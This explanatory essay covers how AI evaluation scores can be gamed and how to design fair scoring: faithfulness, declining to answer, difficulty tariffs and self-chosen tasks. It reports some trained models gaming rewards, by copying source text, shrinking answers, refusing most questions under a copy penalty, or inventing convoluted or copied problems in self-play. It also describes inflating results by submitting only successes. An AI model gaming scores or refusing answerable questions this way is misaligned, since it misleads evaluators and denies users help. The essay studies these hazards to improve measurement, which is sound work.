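When a system answers from documents, it can avoid errors by copying them. Evaluators often measure the *faithfulness* of such an answer, the share of its sentences that the documents support. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) report that human checkers found 1.9% of copied sentences unsupported, and 12.2% of sentences that models had written themselves. At those rates, an answer with no copied sentences would average 87.8% for faithfulness, a half-copied answer 93.0%, and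 a fully copied answer 98.1%.

Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B to raise its faithfulness score. The score on one set of questions rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, but the share of copied text rose from 39% to 73% and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. The answers also contained fewer of the expected facts. When the researchers added a penalty for copying, the model copied less but declined 64.5% of the questions, up from 6.1%.

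Pham and colleagues cite earlier research on summaries that also found gains in faithfulness often came from copying. An evaluator can allow for this by comparing faithfulness only between summaries or answers with about the same share of copied text. Pham and colleagues similarly calculate the error rate only for sentences in which less than half of the text is copied. They also count how many of these sentences in each answer are supported, because a system could lower its error rate by writing fewer of them.

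They used the same idea to train models, giving credit only to sentences that the model wrote itself, that the documents support, and that say more than the question did. Across five sets of questions, the average error rate of Qwen3.5-9B's own sentences fell from 4.7% to 2.9%, and the average number of supported ones per answer rose from 2.2 to 3.0. The trained model also declined to answer less often, including on questions that the documents did not answer. On those questions, a judge preferred the original model's refusal.

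### Declining to answer

A system can avoid errors by declining questions, so many benchmarks give no credit for declining. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that on MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, an attempt never scores worse than declining. To maximize its score, a system should therefore always guess, which is bad practice for a medical or legal assistant.

Newer tests score declining in different ways. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) adds one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining, then scales the average to run from −100 to 100. *Jais 3* (November 2026), a report on an Arabic-centred language model, uses two other measures. One is the F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The other is the non-hallucination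 rate, the share of declined questions among those the model either declined or got wrong.

The scoring rule can determine which system ranks higher. Suppose that on 1,000 questions, a cautious system gets 360 right and 40 wrong and declines 600, while a bold one gets 600 right and 200 wrong and declines 200.

| Rule | Cautious system | Bold system | System that always declines |
|---|---|---|---|
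| Right, out of all questions | 36% | 60% | 0% |
| Right, out of questions answered | 90% | 75% | undefined |
| F-score | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Right minus wrong, per 100 questions | 32 | 40 | 0 |
| Right minus three times wrong, per 100 questions | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-hallucination rate | 94% | 50% | 100% |

A system can easily raise its accuracy on the questions it answers by declining more questions. One method that Amatya and colleagues tested raised this accuracy from 18.1% to 21.5% on a set of short factual questions, while accuracy across all questions fell from 3.4% to 3.2%.

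The penalty for wrong answers determines how sure a system should be before it answers. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. If it loses three times as many, the threshold is 75%. The evaluator should base the penalty on the harm a wrong answer would do in the intended use, and tell the systems what the penalty is.

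Jackson and colleagues told the models that declining was better than a wrong answer, but in November 2025 only three of 36 models scored above zero. A model that declined all 6,000 questions would therefore have come fourth, though every model tested attempted at least 42% of them. The scoring rule still favoured caution. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, answered 39%. Their published error rates imply that Haiku nevertheless scored higher, at about −6 compared with about −10 for GPT-5.

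An evaluator can plot accuracy against the share of questions answered instead of relying on one penalty. Each system answers every question and rates its confidence in each answer. The evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident and calculates the accuracy of the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. Suppose the bold system gets 384 of its 400 most confident answers right, or 96%. The cautious system got 90% on the 400 it chose to answer, so the bold system is more accurate when both answer 40% of the questions. The cautious system's 90% to 75% lead came from answering fewer questions.

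### Compare at equal levels of attempt

In all of these cases, the evaluator can measure how much each output attempts and compare quality only between outputs that attempt about the same amount. In factual writing, the amount could be the number of distinct claims left after a filter such as Core removes padding. For example, suppose two systems each write 100 biographies, and the evaluator sorts them into three bands by number of claims.

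| Distinct claims | Brief system: answers | Brief system: precision | Detailed system: answers | Detailed system: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | 80 | 96% | 10 | 97% |
| 16–30 | 15 | 88% | 30 | 91% |
| 31–45 | 5 | 80% | 60 | 85% |
| Average over all answers | | 94% | | 88% |
| Average over the three bands | | 88% | | 91% |

The detailed system is more precise in every band, but the brief system has a plain average 6 points higher because most of its answers are in the easiest band. Giving each band the same weight for both systems puts the detailed system ahead.

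The evaluator should fix the bands and their weights before seeing the quality scores, since a different division could favour a different system. The weights can reflect how much detail users usually want. If a system has no outputs in a band, the evaluator should report the gap, compare the systems on the bands they share, and give a zero only if the task required outputs in the missing band. The evaluator should also be cautious about bands with few outputs. The brief system's 80% comes from five biographies, so one bad one could account for most of its shortfall.

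Sorting outputs afterwards is also flawed because the systems still decide when to say more. A system may write long biographies only of famous people, about whom it knows a lot, and short ones of everyone else. Its long answers would then look more precise than those of a system that also attempts detailed biographies of obscure people. To prevent this, the evaluator can set the amount in the request, for instance by asking every system for ten facts about each person in one run and forty in another. Every system then covers the same people at both levels. A third run with no set amount shows how much each system attempts when it can choose.

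## Combine difficulty and execution in one score

An evaluator may want to combine an answer's difficulty rating and execution mark into one number. Gymnastics adds the two and diving multiplies them. Either rule gives a plausible total for a finished performance. But developers train and prompt AI systems to score well, so a system that can choose its task will tend to choose the one that scores highest. Before adopting a rule, an evaluator should work out which tasks a system would choose solely to maximise its score.

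The next three subsections derive the answer under these assumptions. The system gets one attempt at a task, which either succeeds or fails. Its chance of success, p, follows the Rasch model. The system knows its own ability and picks the task with the highest expected score, and b is the difficulty of that task. The derivations use the fact that, under the Rasch model, a small increase in b lowers p by p × (1 − p) times that increase.

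### Adding the two

Suppose a success earns 10 points for execution, a failure earns none, and the task's difficulty is added to the score either way. The expected score is b + 10p, where b is the difficulty and p is the probability of success. For a system of ability 2, that is 8.8 points on a task of difficulty 0 and 7.0 on a task of difficulty 2. On a task of difficulty 10, the system has a 0.03% chance of success, yet its expected score is just over 10. At difficulty 20 the expected score is 20, and it keeps rising without limit as the tasks get harder, even though the system is almost certain to fail them.

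Even if difficulty has a smaller weight, a hard enough task can still outweigh poor execution, because the execution mark has a ceiling and difficulty does not. The credit for difficulty therefore has to depend on completing the task. Gymnastics does this in part, since a gymnast who falls during an element loses that element's difficulty value.

If both parts of the score require success, the expected score is p × (b + 10). It is highest when

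(1 − p) × (b + 10) = 1

and the system of ability 2 now picks a task of difficulty −0.18, on which it succeeds 90% of the time. If success earned 1 point for execution instead of 10, it would pick a difficulty of 1.56 and succeed 61% of the time. The evaluator's choice of points for execution thus determines how much risk the system takes.

### Multiplying by difficulty

With a product, the tariff is simply b, and the expected score is b × p. Raising b slightly gains p from the higher tariff and loses b × p × (1 − p) from the lower chance of success. The gain and the loss are equal when

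p = 1 − 1/b

which requires b to be above 1. Combining this with the Rasch formula gives ability = b + ln(b − 1), so we can calculate what each system picks.

| Ability | Difficulty picked | Chance of success | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.28 | 22% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 1 |
| 3.69 | 3 | 67% | 2 |
| 6.39 | 5 | 80% | 4 |

Stronger systems choose safer tasks because they lose more when they fail. Success rates alone would make the strongest system look far more reliable than the weakest, even though part of the difference comes from the tariff.

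If every system chose its task perfectly, the expected scores would still rank the systems correctly despite the choice effect. This holds for any positive tariff that a system earns only by succeeding, because the abler system could always choose the same task as the weaker one and succeed more often.

A more serious problem is that the logit scale has no natural zero. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty changes none of the Rasch model's predictions, but it changes the expected score from p × b to p × (b + 10). The system that used to choose tasks with even odds of success now chooses tasks with a 90% chance of success. When difficulties are negative, succeeding lowers the score. In the first section's example, system A succeeded on 73% of its tasks of difficulty 1, and B on 88% of its tasks of difficulty −1. The product gives A 0.73 points and B −0.88, although B would have scored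 0 by failing every task.

Diving avoids negative credit because every degree of difficulty is positive. Its ratings are not logits, so the percentages above do not apply, but the trade-off is similar. In *Maximizing Diver Score by Examining Discrepancies in Diver Competency and Judges' Marks*, McGee (2023) describes how a diver's list of dives must be hard enough to be competitive while staying within the diver's ability.

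### An exponential tariff

A tariff of exp(kb), with k between 0 and 1, solves the problem of the zero point. The expected score is exp(kb) × p. A small increase in b raises the tariff by k in proportion and lowers the chance of success by 1 − p in proportion. The two balance when

p = 1 − k

so every system, weak or strong, picks tasks on which it has the same chance of success. Its choice then reveals its ability:

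ability = b + ln((1 − k) / k)

With k = 0.5, the system picks a task whose difficulty equals its ability and succeeds half the time. Under the Rasch model, this task also gives the most information about the system's ability, as measured by Fisher information. With k = 0.2, the system picks a task 1.39 logits easier and succeeds 80% of the time, which may suit an evaluator who wants to see it work at the reliability customers expect. If k is 1 or more, no task is best, because a harder one always has a higher expected score.

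Moving the zero of the scale multiplies every score by the same factor, so it doesn't change choices or rankings. But the value of k can affect which system ranks higher when systems have not chosen optimally. On the records above, A scores 1.21 points and B scores 0.53 at k = 0.5, but B leads for any k below 0.09.

The tariff also rises quickly with difficulty. With k = 0.5, a success at difficulty 6 scores about 20 times as much as one at difficulty 0, so one lucky success on a hard task can dominate the average of a short test.

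### Partial credit, caution and repeated attempts

Judges of open-ended work usually give graded marks instead of a pass or fail. The results stay the same if the average mark, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls with difficulty just as p does. But judges often give some marks to a reasonable attempt that fails, which brings back the problem with sums. Suppose a hopeless attempt gets 10% of the marks. With k = 0.5, a system of ability 2 then averages 1.5 points at difficulty 2 and 14.9 at difficulty 10. The evaluator can prevent this by setting a minimum mark below which an answer gets no credit for difficulty.

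A system may also prefer a safe score to a gamble with a higher average. If its utility is the square root of its score, it chooses p = 1 − k/2 under the exponential tariff. With k = 0.5, it aims for 75% success and picks tasks 1.1 logits below its ability. An evaluator who infers ability from that choice and assumes the system is indifferent to risk would underestimate its ability by 1.1 logits.

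In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found evidence of such caution in language models. They offered models a series of nine contracts to write Python functions. A model earned $1 for a correct function, lost $1 for an incorrect one, and could decline any contract. From the models' decisions and stated chances of success, they worked out how much each model valued a further dollar. Every model was risk-averse, whether it had won or lost money so far.

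Repeated attempts favor harder tasks if the system reports only its best result. With ten independent attempts and k = 0.5, the best choice is a task 2.1 logits above the system's ability. Each attempt has an 11% chance of success, but the system has a 69% chance of succeeding at least once. With 100 attempts, the best choice is 4.4 logits above its ability.

Real attempts are less independent than this. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Extra attempts help only on the remaining third, so the figures of 2.1 and 4.4 logits are too high for such a system. The evaluator should still count every attempt, or score only the first, as figure skating does with repeated elements.

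### What trained systems do with a scoring rule

Self-play experiments show how systems respond when training rewards them for picking tasks. One model invents problems, another tries to solve them, and training rewards the first based on how the second does. Like a system that chooses its own task in an evaluation, the inventor picks tasks to maximise a score, but it does not solve them itself.

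Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained such a pair on theorems whose proofs a computer can check. The solver made eight attempts at each problem. The inventor's reward was 1 minus the share of attempts that succeeded, but it was zero if none succeeded or if the problem was among the easiest 30% of its batch. Without the batch rule, the expected reward would be highest for problems the solver gets right about 26% of the time.

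That rule does not require a problem to be worth solving. When it was the only reward, the inventor began to write needlessly complicated problems. Over 80% had conclusions that joined several statements with "or", and the conclusions became very long. The researchers then had another model score each problem for relevance and clarity, and multiplied the reward by that score. With this change, the share of conclusions joined with "or" stayed close to its level in the original theorems.

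The rule in *CompassPlay* (2026) failed differently. It rewarded an inventor for problems that would train the solver in the same direction as a theorem the inventor had been shown. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible problems were near copies of that theorem. When the reward was for difficulty instead, the share of near copies had fallen below 1% by the 40th round. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty reduced the copying. These results come from single training runs, but both failures suggest that an evaluator should check whether a task meets the original request before giving credit for its difficulty.

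A 50% solver success rate may also be a better target for measurement than for training. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested a reward that was highest at that rate, and final accuracy fell by 2%.

### How well systems forecast their own success

The derivations assume that a system knows its ability. Barkan and colleagues tested this by asking models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at these predictions, although successive Claude models did improve.

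In the contract experiment, each model could solve about half of the tasks offered. After a series of failures, all of them still predicted that they would succeed more than half the time. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to earn more, mostly by declining more contracts rather than by getting better at telling which ones they could complete. The models mostly applied a consistent threshold, accepting a contract when their stated chance of success was above it. They therefore behaved much like the maximiser in the derivations, with some added caution, but their forecasts were poor.

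The researchers had to turn off hidden reasoning in both experiments because a model could otherwise solve the task before forecasting. They allowed it in a third experiment on longer software repairs, where the reasoning models forecast no better than the others.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding models on 100 difficult software repairs. A second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began or after seeing the finished repair.

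| Model | Actual success | Average forecast after the work | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. All three models had slightly higher AUCs before the work than after it. The researchers attribute this to plausible-looking repairs, but none of the differences is statistically significant. Gemini's forecasts before the work averaged 99%, so they would have been little help in choosing a task.

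Ranking tasks by difficulty might be easier than giving probabilities. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) asked models to sort groups of four exam questions by how hard the model itself would find them. Larger models ordered about 70% of the pairs correctly and smaller ones about 60% (guessing would give 50%). Reasoning models averaged 68.3%, and comparable models without reasoning averaged 68.7%. However, the benchmark counted a question as harder if the model got it wrong. When the model got both questions in a pair right or both wrong, the one with the longer answer counted as harder. The reasoning models answered 88% of the questions correctly, so most of their pairs tested whether they could predict which answer would be longer.

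Asking a model about effort instead of confidence can improve its forecast of whether it will answer correctly. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested models that could decline hard questions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 28% right when it had to answer everything. When it could decline, it got 32% of its answers right, rising to 35% when it first considered its confidence and 39% when it first considered the effort needed. Gemini 3.0 Flash stayed between 52% and 53% in all four conditions because it rarely chose well which questions to decline.

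Developers could probably train systems to forecast better if a score rewarded it. *IntroLM* (Hosseini Kasnavieh, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) added a small trained component to Qwen3-8B that predicted, before the model wrote anything, whether its answer would be right, with an AUC of 0.90 on question answering. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) found that the internal activity of small models predicted success on coding tasks better than their output did. A developer could use either method to steer a model's choice of task, though neither has the model state a forecast. The models in all these studies are older than the leading ones of late 2026, which may be better at predicting their own success.

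Under the exponential tariff, a system that slightly misjudges its own ability loses little of its expected score. With k = 0.5, an error of one logit in either direction lowers the expected score by 11%, two logits by 35%, and three by 57%. GPT-5.2-Codex forecast a success rate of 73% but achieved 35%, an error of roughly 1.6 logits. A system that overrated itself this much when choosing a task would succeed 17% of the time and lose a quarter of its expected score.

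Such errors can reverse a ranking. A system that overestimates its ability by more than about 2.2 logits will score below a system that is one logit weaker but estimates its ability accurately. Overconfident systems choose hard tasks too, so the difficulty a system chooses becomes a poor guide to its ability, and the evaluator also needs its results.

### Reporting a curve instead

Any single score mixes ability with self-knowledge, attitude to risk and the evaluator's choice of k. An evaluator can avoid much of this mixing by reporting how execution changes with difficulty. The simplest such report gives the average difficulty attempted and the average execution mark. If one system is ahead on both, the evaluator can rank it first without a tariff that rises with difficulty. The two averages don't settle which system is better when each is ahead on one, as with A and B.

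A curve contains more information. METR gives AI agents software tasks of different lengths and fits the curve

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ln(horizon) − ln(task time))))

Task time is how long a human expert needs to complete a task. The horizon is the task time at which the agent has a 50% chance of success, and the slope measures how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which equals the 50% horizon multiplied by (1/4)^(1/slope). It doesn't report a 99% horizon, because that would require many more tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort it. Every agent attempts the same tasks, so the choice effect doesn't influence the curves.

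Two such curves can cross. In late 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, and its 80% horizon was 32 minutes. Opus is therefore ahead at one level of reliability and behind at the other. The formula gives these success rates:

| Task time for an expert | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
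|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 88% | 92% |
| 46 minutes | 75% | 75% |
| 2 hours | 63% | 56% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 28% |

### When two curves cross

The evaluator should first check whether the crossing is real. The interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% horizon runs from 75 to 350 minutes, which includes the estimate for Opus. The slopes are uncertain too. METR (2026) fitted the curves in several ways and compared how well each predicted results on held-out groups of tasks. The most accurate version gave every model the same slope, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model added more noise than information. Curves with the same slope never cross, so the model with the longer horizon leads at every task length.

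Separate slopes can also lower a model's score when its results improve. METR replaced Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with perfect ones. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper without the few failures on easy tasks. The horizons in the table above date from before March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake that had made all its curves slightly too shallow.

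If the crossing remains after such checks, the evaluator can report the range of difficulty where each system leads. Users can then weight the curve by their own mix of tasks. Given the figures above, a user whose tasks take an expert either 10 minutes or 8 hours would complete more of them with Opus if more than about 21% were 8-hour tasks. If the 8-hour tasks are also worth more, the break-even share is lower.

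The range must stay within the tasks the evaluator has tested. METR warned in May 2026 that its time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

### Users still need a ranking

A buyer has to pick one system, and few buyers will study a set of curves. If the evaluator publishes no ranking, somebody else will probably make one, perhaps by averaging success rates over whatever tasks the systems chose, which would bring back the choice effect. This is a good reason to publish a ranking, but the ranking needn't be universal. The evaluator can rank systems by expected success on a stated mix of tasks and publish the curves too, so that users with other needs can weight the tasks differently.

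An evaluator who cannot give every system the same tasks may have to use a tariff. The exponential tariff is the easiest to defend, provided that the evaluator announces k in advance, counts all attempts and reports whether nearby values of k change the ranking.

Even a correct ranking does not show whether the best system is good enough for the job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. The two models named in the title lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, but none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

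## Estimate ability from tasks the system chose

Evaluators often have only a record of the tasks that systems chose for themselves, such as the problems they solved from a public list. Item response theory can compare the abilities of test takers who answered different questions, but when they chose those questions themselves, the comparison is sound only if their choices meet two conditions. Research on exams that let candidates choose their questions suggests that the choices often don't meet them.

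### Comparing candidates who answered different questions

The percentage of correct answers can make a hard question look easier than an easy one. Cankar (2010), in *Allowing Examinee Choice in Educational Testing*, imagines an exam with one hard and one easy question. If able candidates choose the hard one and solve it, while weak candidates choose the easy one and struggle, the hard question will have the higher percentage correct. IRT can correct this when everyone also answers some common questions. Results on those questions show that the people who chose the hard question were more able, and the model accounts for this when estimating the question's difficulty.

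Physics candidates in Slovenia's national school-leaving exam answer 40 compulsory multiple-choice questions, then choose four of five longer ones, which carry half the marks. The five should be equally hard. Cankar fitted a Rasch model to the results of 1,498 candidates in 2009 and estimated the difficulties of the first three at −0.33, 0.51 and 0.95. Two candidates of equal ability could therefore expect different marks depending on which question each left out.

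Cankar saw no straightforward link between choice and ability, so the analysis assumes that answers to skipped questions are missing at random. The exam results cannot confirm this assumption, because nobody knows how a candidate would have done on the fifth question.

### When the evaluator can ignore the choice

*Item Response Theory Models Applied to Data Allowing Examinee Choice* (Bradlow and Thomas, 1998) shows what must be true of the choices for a standard IRT analysis to be valid. Let R be the record of which tasks each system chose, S the results the evaluator sees, U the results the systems would have had on the tasks they skipped, a the systems' abilities, and d the tasks' difficulties.

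One condition, which we can call *no foresight*, is that the choices carry no further information about the unseen results:

P(R | S, U, a, d) = P(R | S, a, d)

The other, *no sorting*, is that the choices do not depend on ability or difficulty either, once the evaluator has the visible results:

P(R | S, a, d) = P(R | S)

Pena and colleagues explain that, in an exam, no foresight means candidates cannot tell which questions they would get right, and no sorting means stronger candidates do not generally pick easier or harder questions than weaker ones.

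These conditions are enough because of how they simplify the probability of the complete record, which is P(R | S, U, a, d) × P(S, U | a, d). If both hold, the first factor reduces to P(R | S), which doesn't depend on ability or difficulty. It therefore can't affect which abilities and difficulties fit best, and the evaluator can leave it out. Statisticians call such a choice *ignorable*, and any other *non-ignorable*. A system that works through a list in alphabetical order makes an ignorable choice. So does one that changes topic after every failure, because that choice depends only on results the evaluator can see.

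Sorting causes much less error if the evaluator has already calibrated the tasks on a reference panel. The first section's example involves sorting because the abler system, A, chose harder tasks than B. With the difficulties known, the Rasch formula correctly converts A's 73% success rate on tasks of difficulty 1 into an ability of 1 + 1 = 2, and B's 88% on tasks of difficulty −1 into an ability of −1 + 2 = 1. Foresight is a more serious problem because it inflates the ability estimate even when every difficulty rating is correct.

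### Picking the better of two tasks

Suppose a system of ability 0 can choose between two tasks of difficulty 0. It has a 50% chance on each, and the two results are independent. If it can foresee both results, it picks a task that it will solve whenever there is one. It fails only when it would have failed at both, which happens 25% of the time, so its success rate is 75%. An evaluator who knows that the task has a difficulty of 0 calculates its ability as

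ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10

although the true value is 0. The choice has inflated the estimate by 1.10 logits. With three tasks to choose from, the success rate is 87.5% and the inflation is 1.95 logits. With ten, the success rate is 99.9% and the inflation is 6.9 logits.

A system can get the same benefit as perfect foresight by attempting both tasks and submitting the one it solved. This is easy when a computer can check the answers, as with formal proofs and much software. A developer who publishes only the system's successes produces the same record.

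A system that has to forecast its results gains less. When it would succeed at one of the two tasks and fail at the other, its chance of picking the right one equals the AUC of its forecasts, so its overall success rate is 0.25 + 0.5 × AUC. Of the three coding models Kaddour and colleagues tested, the best forecaster had an AUC of 0.64 before starting work. That would give it a 57% success rate and inflate its ability estimate by 0.28 logits. With ten tasks to choose from, the inflation would be about 0.8 logits, assuming its forecasts for successes and failures follow normal curves of equal width. These figures are probably too high, because part of that AUC may come from telling hard tasks from easy ones, which doesn't help when all the tasks are equally hard.

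If all systems chose from the same tasks and could predict their own success equally well, the ranking would still be correct, because the abler system would succeed more often. In practice, some developers can afford many more private attempts than others.

Pena and colleagues simulated both problems and got very different results. In each simulation, 1,000 candidates chose 20 of 50 questions, and a standard Rasch model estimated the difficulties. When candidates were ten times as likely to pick a question no harder than their ability level, most of the model's 95% intervals in an example data set contained the true difficulty. When candidates were ten times as likely to pick a question they would answer correctly, none of the intervals in the corresponding example did, and the model greatly underestimated the difficulties.

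### How exam candidates choose

To test for foresight, researchers need results on the questions that candidates would have skipped. Thissen, Wainer and Wang (1993), in *On the Viability of Some Untestable Assumptions in Equating Exams*, got these results by asking high-school students which questions they would rather answer and then having them answer every question. Patterson (2013), in *Examining the Impact of Examinee-Selected Constructed Response Items*, describes the test as 20 multiple-choice questions from the Advanced Placement chemistry exam, with a choice between questions in three pairs. Pena and colleagues report 225 students, while the library record of the 1993 report, Wang (1993), lists 213.

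In one pair, item 12 was much harder than item 11, and only 20% of the students preferred item 12. Those students did far better on item 11, so they had chosen poorly. The students who preferred item 11 did better on both items than those who preferred item 12.

In a real exam, only a weaker fifth of the students would have answered item 12, and their results would not have shown how the rest would have done on it. The students who chose it would also have lost marks for choosing badly, in addition to any they lost through weakness in chemistry. Thissen and colleagues conclude that a test with choice can be fair only when the choice is unnecessary. Examiners can adjust fairly for a difference in difficulty only if they know how candidates would have answered the questions they skipped. They can find that out by making everyone answer every question, but that removes the choice.

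Other studies suggest that candidates often choose well. Patterson cites an experiment by Bridgeman, Morgan and Wang (1997) in which students picked one of two essay topics but wrote on both. Depending on the topic, 61% to 92% had picked the one on which they scored higher. In another experiment Patterson cites, on a trial section of the Graduate Record Examinations, people who chose a question scored 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations higher on it than people who had to answer it. But in a state writing test in Georgia, students with a choice of two topics did no better than students without one. Linn, Betebenner and Wheeler (1998), in *Problem choice by test takers*, found that scores on Oregon's state test differed according to which of two problems students chose, and that the scores needed some adjustment before being used for important decisions. Because these results vary so much, an evaluator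 of AI systems cannot take a standard correction from the exam literature.

### Which way the estimates go wrong

Bradlow and Thomas simulated 5,000 candidates and 200 questions to test how a standard IRT model performs with such choices. Each candidate answered 50 compulsory questions and one question from each of 75 pairs.

| How the candidates chose | Error in the estimated difficulties |
|---|---|
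| At random | Negligible |
| With foresight of their own results | Too low for compulsory questions, and lower still for optional ones |
| According to their ability | Too high for hard questions, too low for easy ones |

In the simulation of choice by ability, above-average candidates picked the easier question 95% of the time, and below-average candidates picked the harder one 95% of the time. Almost all the answers to each optional question therefore came from one half of the candidates. The errors in estimated ability followed the same pattern as the errors in difficulty, so strong and weak candidates looked further apart in ability than they were.

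Patterson doubts that weak candidates would almost always choose the harder question, and thinks it more likely that they cannot tell which is harder. In Patterson's own simulation of an essay exam, able candidates picked the easier question and the others chose without regard to difficulty. This milder rule still caused serious problems in estimating question difficulty and marker severity. An evaluator who uses self-chosen work to correct for harsh AI judges may face the same problem.

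Everyone answered the compulsory questions, so the errors in the estimates for those questions can only have come from fitting them together with the optional ones. Adding some shared tasks to an AI system's self-chosen record is therefore not enough to prevent such errors. The evaluator should calibrate the shared tasks separately, on complete results, and hold their difficulties fixed while estimating everything else.

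### The case against choice in exams

Examiners normally *equate* different versions of a test by adjusting scores for differences in difficulty. Wainer, Wang and Thissen (1991), in *How Well Can We Equate Test Forms That Are Constructed by Examinees?*, warned that the usual methods do not strictly apply when candidates put together their own version. Wainer and Thissen (1994), in *On Examinee Choice in Educational Testing*, concluded that choice does not bring out candidates' best performance and is unfair unless examiners can equate the questions. Equating them requires answers from an unselected sample of fully motivated candidates.

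The same report concludes that statistical methods cannot equate portfolios, because each candidate may submit a different one. A developer's showcase of its system's best proofs or programs is a portfolio in this sense.

Patterson relays another argument from Wainer and Thissen, that if a test measures a single ability, equating cancels the advantage of an easier question, so candidates gain nothing by choosing. If candidates gain because they know some topics better, the test measures several abilities, and their scores are not comparable. Patterson replies that the topics may differ only on the surface. An exam in historical analysis could let students write about different periods and still measure one skill, if the examiners matched the questions carefully. Wainer and Thissen also accept choices that are irrelevant to what the test measures. For most open-ended AI tasks, though, choosing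 a different problem changes which abilities the system needs.

### Equally hard subjects that look unequal

*The effect of subject choice on the apparent relative difficulty* (Bramley, 2016) shows what can happen when there is more than one ability. Bramley simulated 10,000 students with scores in mathematics, physics, chemistry and art. Scores in the three scientific subjects correlated at 0.9 with one another and at 0.5 with art scores. All four subjects had practically the same spread of grades, from 0 to 8, so they were equally hard by construction. Each student then took only their two best subjects.

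Bramley compared the subjects using Kelly's method, which Scotland has used for the same purpose. The method adjusts each subject's grades until students, on average, do as well in that subject as in their others.

| Subject | Average grade if everyone takes it | Average grade of those who choose it | Kelly's adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.66 | 5.21 | +0.21 |
| Physics | 4.67 | 5.19 | +0.22 |
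| Chemistry | 4.67 | 5.18 | +0.22 |
| Art | 4.67 | 5.40 | −0.64 |

Kelly's method rates art 0.86 of a grade easier than the sciences, although art is exactly as hard. Students who are weak in physics are usually weak in mathematics and chemistry too, so they are more likely to have art among their two best subjects. Students who took mathematics with art averaged 4.56 in mathematics, while those who took it with another science averaged 5.54. The method compares the art students' good art grades with their mediocre science grades and attributes the difference to art being easy.

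Compulsory subjects only partly solve this problem. Nearly everyone in England takes mathematics and English at 16, but Bramley argues that a subject only loosely related to those two will still look easier than it is if students choose it because they are good at it. The same could happen with AI systems if, for example, every shared task is a coding task and systems choose legal drafting only when they are good at it. They will do better at drafting than their coding results predict, so the model will underestimate how difficult drafting is. The shared tasks should therefore include every kind of work that systems can choose.

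### Putting the choice into the model

Statisticians have tried to repair the estimates by modelling the choice as well as the answers. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2012), in *Item response models for examinee-selected items*, add a term for how well each person chooses. In its simplest form, the model is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability + choice effect − difficulty)))

In the example with two tasks, the system has an ability of 0 and a choice effect of 1.10. From its results on chosen tasks, an evaluator can estimate only the sum of the two. Tasks that everyone must do have no choice effect, so an evaluator who also has results on those can estimate ability alone and subtract it from the sum to get the choice effect.

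In simulations, the model recovered the true values well, and it fitted better than standard models even when people didn't choose the way it assumed. On data from a college entrance exam, it indicated that more able candidates generally made better choices. But Pena and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues do not claim the estimates are valid when choices violate Bradlow and Thomas's conditions in the ways Bradlow and Thomas simulated. One reason for caution is that the model gives each system a single choice effect, but in the worked example the effect rose from 1.10 to 1.95 logits when the menu grew from two tasks to three.

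Liu and Wang (2017), whose work Pena and colleagues also describe, model the choice itself. Each possible selection k gets a slope and an intercept, and the probability that a person makes it is

exp(slope k × tendency + intercept k) / the sum of the same expression over all possible selections

where the tendency is a personal trait that may be correlated with ability. The number of possible selections soon becomes unmanageable. There are about 47 trillion ways to choose 20 questions from 50, and with two parameters for each and at least ten candidates per parameter, the model would need some 940 trillion candidates. Even for a single choice from the 700 Erdős problems that Aletheia attempted, it would need 14,000 AI systems. The model also assumes that, for a given tendency, the choice does not depend on the results. A system that tries two tasks and submits the one that worked breaks this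 assumption completely.

Pena and colleagues' own 2018 model avoids listing all the selections by counting how many candidates chose each pair of questions. From these counts, it calculates how central each question is in the pattern of choices. If candidates tend to pick questions they can answer, the central questions will be the easy ones. The model therefore uses centrality as a first estimate of difficulty, then adjusts that estimate to fit the answers.

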